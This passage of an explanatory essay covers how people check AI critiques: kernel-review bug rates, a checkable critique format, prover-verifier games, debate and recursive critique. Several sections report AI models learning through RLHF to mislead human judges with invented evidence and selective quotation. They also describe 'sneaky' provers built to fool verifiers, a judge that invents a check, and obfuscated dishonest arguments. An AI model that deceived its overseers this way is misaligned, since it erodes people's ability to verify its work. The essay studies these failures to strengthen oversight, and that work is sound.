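Bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If real bugs were spread randomly over the findings, a 60% hit rate per review would mean that only about a third of the findings were right. If four reviews in ten contain no real bug, and those reviews are as long as the others, at least 40% of the findings are wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the documentation's 20%. The 60% and the 20% can both be correct only if they count different things, for instance if only one includes minor points.

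Bexelbie's own analysis looked at what the findings were about, not whether they were correct. About 9% concerned bugs already in the surrounding code. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. Such a finding may be accurate but still unwelcome, because it gives someone submitting a small patch another person's problem to deal with.

*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) offers a rough comparison between prose reviews and reports of observed failures. It followed a month of emails from Sashiko and from Syzbot, an automated system that runs the kernel on generated inputs and reports crashes.

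| Sender | Emails that got a reply | Emails that led to a confirmed bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sashiko | 21.2% | 9.3% |
| Syzbot | 19.5% | 16.4% |

Developers replied to Syzbot and Sashiko about equally often. But if every confirmation came in a reply, 84% of replies to Syzbot confirmed a bug, compared with 44% for Sashiko. Part of the gap must come from the kinds of bug involved. A crash is wrong whatever the author intended, while Sashiko also comments on flaws that never cause a crash. Authors may also fix a patch after a Sashiko review without replying, which would make its reviews look less useful than they are.

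The paper's own system, ReproCue, takes Sashiko's reviews and tries to write a program that triggers each reported bug. This can take too long to help people decide whether to accept a patch. In one case, Sashiko reported that a patch used memory after releasing it, but developers merged the patch into the main kernel before ReproCue produced a demonstration. The people who approved the patch had only Sashiko's written report. The demonstration could still show maintainers that the bug affected the current code and needed fixing.

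## Written justifications designed to be checked

A judge can't run a summary, an essay or a policy memo, so a critic has to support its complaints about them in writing. The judge can check a written critique quickly if it gives:

1. the exact location of the flaw
2. one claim about that location
3. the quotation or single step of reasoning that supports the claim
4. the consequence for someone who relies on the work
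5. what would show that the claim is wrong

Giving the flaw's location saves the judge from searching for it. Keeping to one claim matters because people may trust a whole answer after confirming any part of it, as Recchia and colleagues suspected their freelancers did. The support is what the judge checks, and the consequence helps separate serious flaws from nitpicks. The last part tells the judge where to look for evidence against the critic, which persuasive prose usually leaves out.

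*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) sets similar standards for people who criticise video captions. Their critiques must be accurate, complete (they identify every error) and constructive (they explain how to fix it). But a proposed fix, such as CriticGPT's advice to use commonpath, is a separate claim, and the judge should be able to reject it and still accept that the flaw exists.

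### One paragraph, two complaints

Suppose that a newspaper article contains this (invented) passage:

The library lent 4,200 books between January and March, up from 3,500 in the same months last year. Staff credit the new children's section. Loans to adults fell slightly.

An AI system summarises it as "Library loans rose by 20% as more adults borrowed books." A critic responds:

> The summary fundamentally misleads readers about the library's recovery. It misunderstands who is behind the growth, which could lead anyone planning the library's budget to damaging conclusions. It also handles the figures carelessly, since the article does not support growth as large as 20%.

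The paragraph makes two complaints in the same confident tone, and one of them is false. The table puts each into the checkable form.

| Part | Complaint about adults | Complaint about the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | "as more adults borrowed books" | "rose by 20%" |
| Claim | Adults did not borrow more books | Loans rose by less than 20% |
| Support | "Loans to adults fell slightly" | Loans rose by 700, and 700 ÷ 4,200 is 17% |
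| Consequence | Readers credit the wrong group | Readers overestimate the growth |
| Wrong if | The article reports a rise in adult loans elsewhere | 700 is 20% of last year's loans |

The complaint about adults holds up when checked against the article. The complaint about the figure fails because the support given for it is wrong. Growth is measured from the starting number, and 700 ÷ 3,500 is exactly 20%. The original paragraph contained no calculation for the judge to check.

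The last row makes the mistake easy to find here, but a careless critic would probably write something less useful, like "the article gives other totals". The judge would then need to know how to calculate a percentage rise. The form reduces how much the judge has to know, but some knowledge is still needed. Nobody appears to have tested this exact form on raters. A critic could also learn to fill in every row convincingly whether or not the flaw is real.

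### What training on approval does to an argument

RLHF could teach a critic to write misleading justifications. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training changes the arguments models make for their answers. In one task, a version of Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, a version of DeepSeek Coder 7B wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

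The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For the questions, they used a reward model that imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and another that learned from ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly judge programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
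| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The judges put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they wrote slightly more tests for the programs after training.

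The trained models invented more convincing evidence and picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers. They also contradicted themselves less, which removed the cue that had most helped participants in Si and colleagues' study. One program written by a trained model passed all the tests its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the official tests.

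When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often, so the problem was the gap between what the reward measured and what was true. The models were small and the judges had little time, so the effect may be a different size in current systems. But training a critic on raters' approval would create the same pressure to mislead them.

### Training one model against another

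Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train models to write easily checked solutions to grade-school maths problems. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a small one from the same family, the *verifier*, estimates whether each is correct. The prover is meant to convince the verifier of right answers when it plays the "helpful" role and of wrong answers when it plays the "sneaky" role.

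Training repeats two steps. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. Then the prover practises both roles against the new verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is:

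- V′ if V′ is positive and the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

The third rule makes the prover learn to be convincing first. When the researchers had it learn its helpful or sneaky role first instead, training went worse. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes. A model trained to check critiques could also learn to rely on style in this way.

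The goal combines *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means the helpful prover gives right answers and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. For critiques, soundness would mean that no invented flaw could pass the check.

To see whether people benefited, the researchers behind OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training for correct answers alone made the model's solutions hard to follow, and contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. After the two-role training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, but the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did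 when trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*.

Contractors also got worse at catching the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, though the researchers warn that this pilot had design flaws. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. A sneaky solution makes Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but "five times" describes the father's age, not Shawna's, so the answer should be 45. A judge who checks only the arithmetic will miss this error. A support line must therefore include the words that a calculation relies on.

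The verifier also has to be the right size. Most experiments used one with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

#### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system with Llama 2 7B in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Their solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and a "translator" that rewrote its solutions kept accuracy at 56.9%. Their version of the older method reached 22.3%, but they note that it lacked a separate stage for reasoning, which may have held it back.

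The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. Training rewards it for making right answers convincing and penalizes it for making wrong ones convincing, so ideally a wrong answer becomes easier to catch in translation. A critic could work the same way, with one model finding flaws and another writing them up so that invented flaws look weak. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. Both methods also need problems with known answers. For critics, planted bugs could provide some of these.

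### Answering the critic

Whoever wrote the work can reply to a critique. For example, they could answer the false two-dot complaint about the "/safedir" program in one line: "abspath has already removed the dots." An exchange like this before a judge is a form of debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. A proposer solved either a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. Both could then respond before the judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

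The table shows how many points of macro-F1 were gained by adding the critic. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking in the cases it judged correctly.

| Debaters and judge | Gain | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
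| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains were large for three pairs and indistinguishable from zero for the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony and summarise them. Since both conditions were missing in both of those pairs, the experiment can't show which one mattered more.

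A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a critique that the judge could check. The task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out values of s below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The critic gave this bound and a failing case, in which the program would accept a total of 3 for three nodes even though the minimum is 5. The judge had accepted the program when there was no critic, but it rejected the program after working through this case.

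In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled that case specially, although the code contained no such rule, and then rejected the objection with high confidence. A checkable objection doesn't help if the judge makes up the check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker checks correctly.

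#### Why replies added little

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, dropping the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure in which an independent critic checks a generated answer once and the judge sees both the answer and the critique.

Their critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing objections, so the proposers had few false complaints to rebut. A one-line reply like the one about abspath might help more against a critic that often invents flaws, though the experiment didn't test this. The judges were also AI models. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people who saw two opposing cases did no better than people without help.

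### Criticising the critique

A judge who can't review the work may still be able to review a critique of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose extending this to critiques of critiques and further levels. In their first experiment, 32 people answered exam questions, compared two answers to pick the right one, or compared two critiques of those answers. On maths questions, accuracy was 66.3% for answering, 82.5% for comparing answers and 90.6% for comparing critiques.

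Each level builds on the work done at the level below, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes as much work. On the maths questions, a vote among several critiques scored 86.6%, still below the higher level. But on the reading questions, the higher level beat the vote by only 0.2 points in English and tied with it in Chinese.

People then judged answers and critiques by the AI model Qwen2.5 on questions too hard for most of them. This table shows how often they chose the right answer.

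| Task and model | Alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

The first level of help gives the largest gain, and the last one lowers accuracy in every row. The percentages are consistent with one judgment on each of 64 questions. If so, moving from answers to critiques means one more question judged correctly for the larger maths model and five more for English. These results are encouraging for one extra level of review but don't support adding many.

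A second critic also adds little if it misses the same problems as the first. In a small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI scrutinised critiques of a conference paper. It raised concerns about all four human critiques and apparently none about its own. Four people who rated the paper based on the AI's critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Reading the same critique may have made the four raters' opinions more alike, which would make a panel look more certain than it should.

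### Objections to short justifications

#### The missing half of the sentence

Suppose the library article had said "Loans to adults fell slightly in January but ended the quarter well above last year." As with the windmill meme, the critic's quotation would be genuine, but the complaint about adults would be false. The judge's interface can reduce this risk by opening the source at the quoted words, so that the judge can read past the critic's excerpt. The "wrong if" line also prompts the judge to look for other mentions of adult loans, which is easy in a short article but much harder in a long one. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study, selective quotation caused trouble even for judges who checked the fragments against the passage.

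The missing context may instead be in the request. If the reader asked for round numbers, it would be unfair for a critique to call "20%" imprecise because the true figure is 19.6%. Judges therefore need to see the request beside the critique.

#### Flaws that are everywhere and nowhere

Some flaws have no single location. Elasky and colleagues mention hidden causal assumptions in scientific proposals and inconsistencies between sections of a text. A critic can show an inconsistency by quoting two passages. It can sometimes replace a general complaint with a count, such as "eight of the nine people quoted work for the company" instead of "this report is one-sided". The judge can check the count but still has to decide whether it makes the report one-sided. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break vague judgments into such small claims, but they have tested it only on code and puzzles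 with known answers.

An argument that an AI can check in a few steps may also be too long for any AI to feasibly write out in a form people can check, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out.

#### Errors that nobody can locate

The hardest objection is the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which Barnes and Christiano named in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in many plausible steps, constructed so that at least one is wrong but neither debater can tell which.

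*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates the problem with a debate over whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two huge primes. A debater argues that it is prime by splitting the numbers from 2 up to its square root into a thousand ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of those thousand claims is false. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the critic knows the argument fails. But finding the false claim means finding a factor, which may be infeasible. A critic that has to point at one claim will probably point at a true one, and a judge who checks that claim will side with the dishonest debater.

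They reply by letting the critic estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of naming the false one. Small doubts add up over a long argument. If the thousand claims were independent and each was 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold would be only 37%. A critic could cast the same doubt on a sound argument, so an honest author must be able to show that the estimates are too low. The researchers support their method with a mathematical proof, not a trial with human judges.

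When a critic can tell that an argument is flawed but can't find the faulty step, it can only guess if it has to name one. It would be honest and correct if it could give a bare flag on the whole argument instead. A rater can't verify that flag directly, but can look up how often the critic's similar flags were right on problems whose answers later became known.
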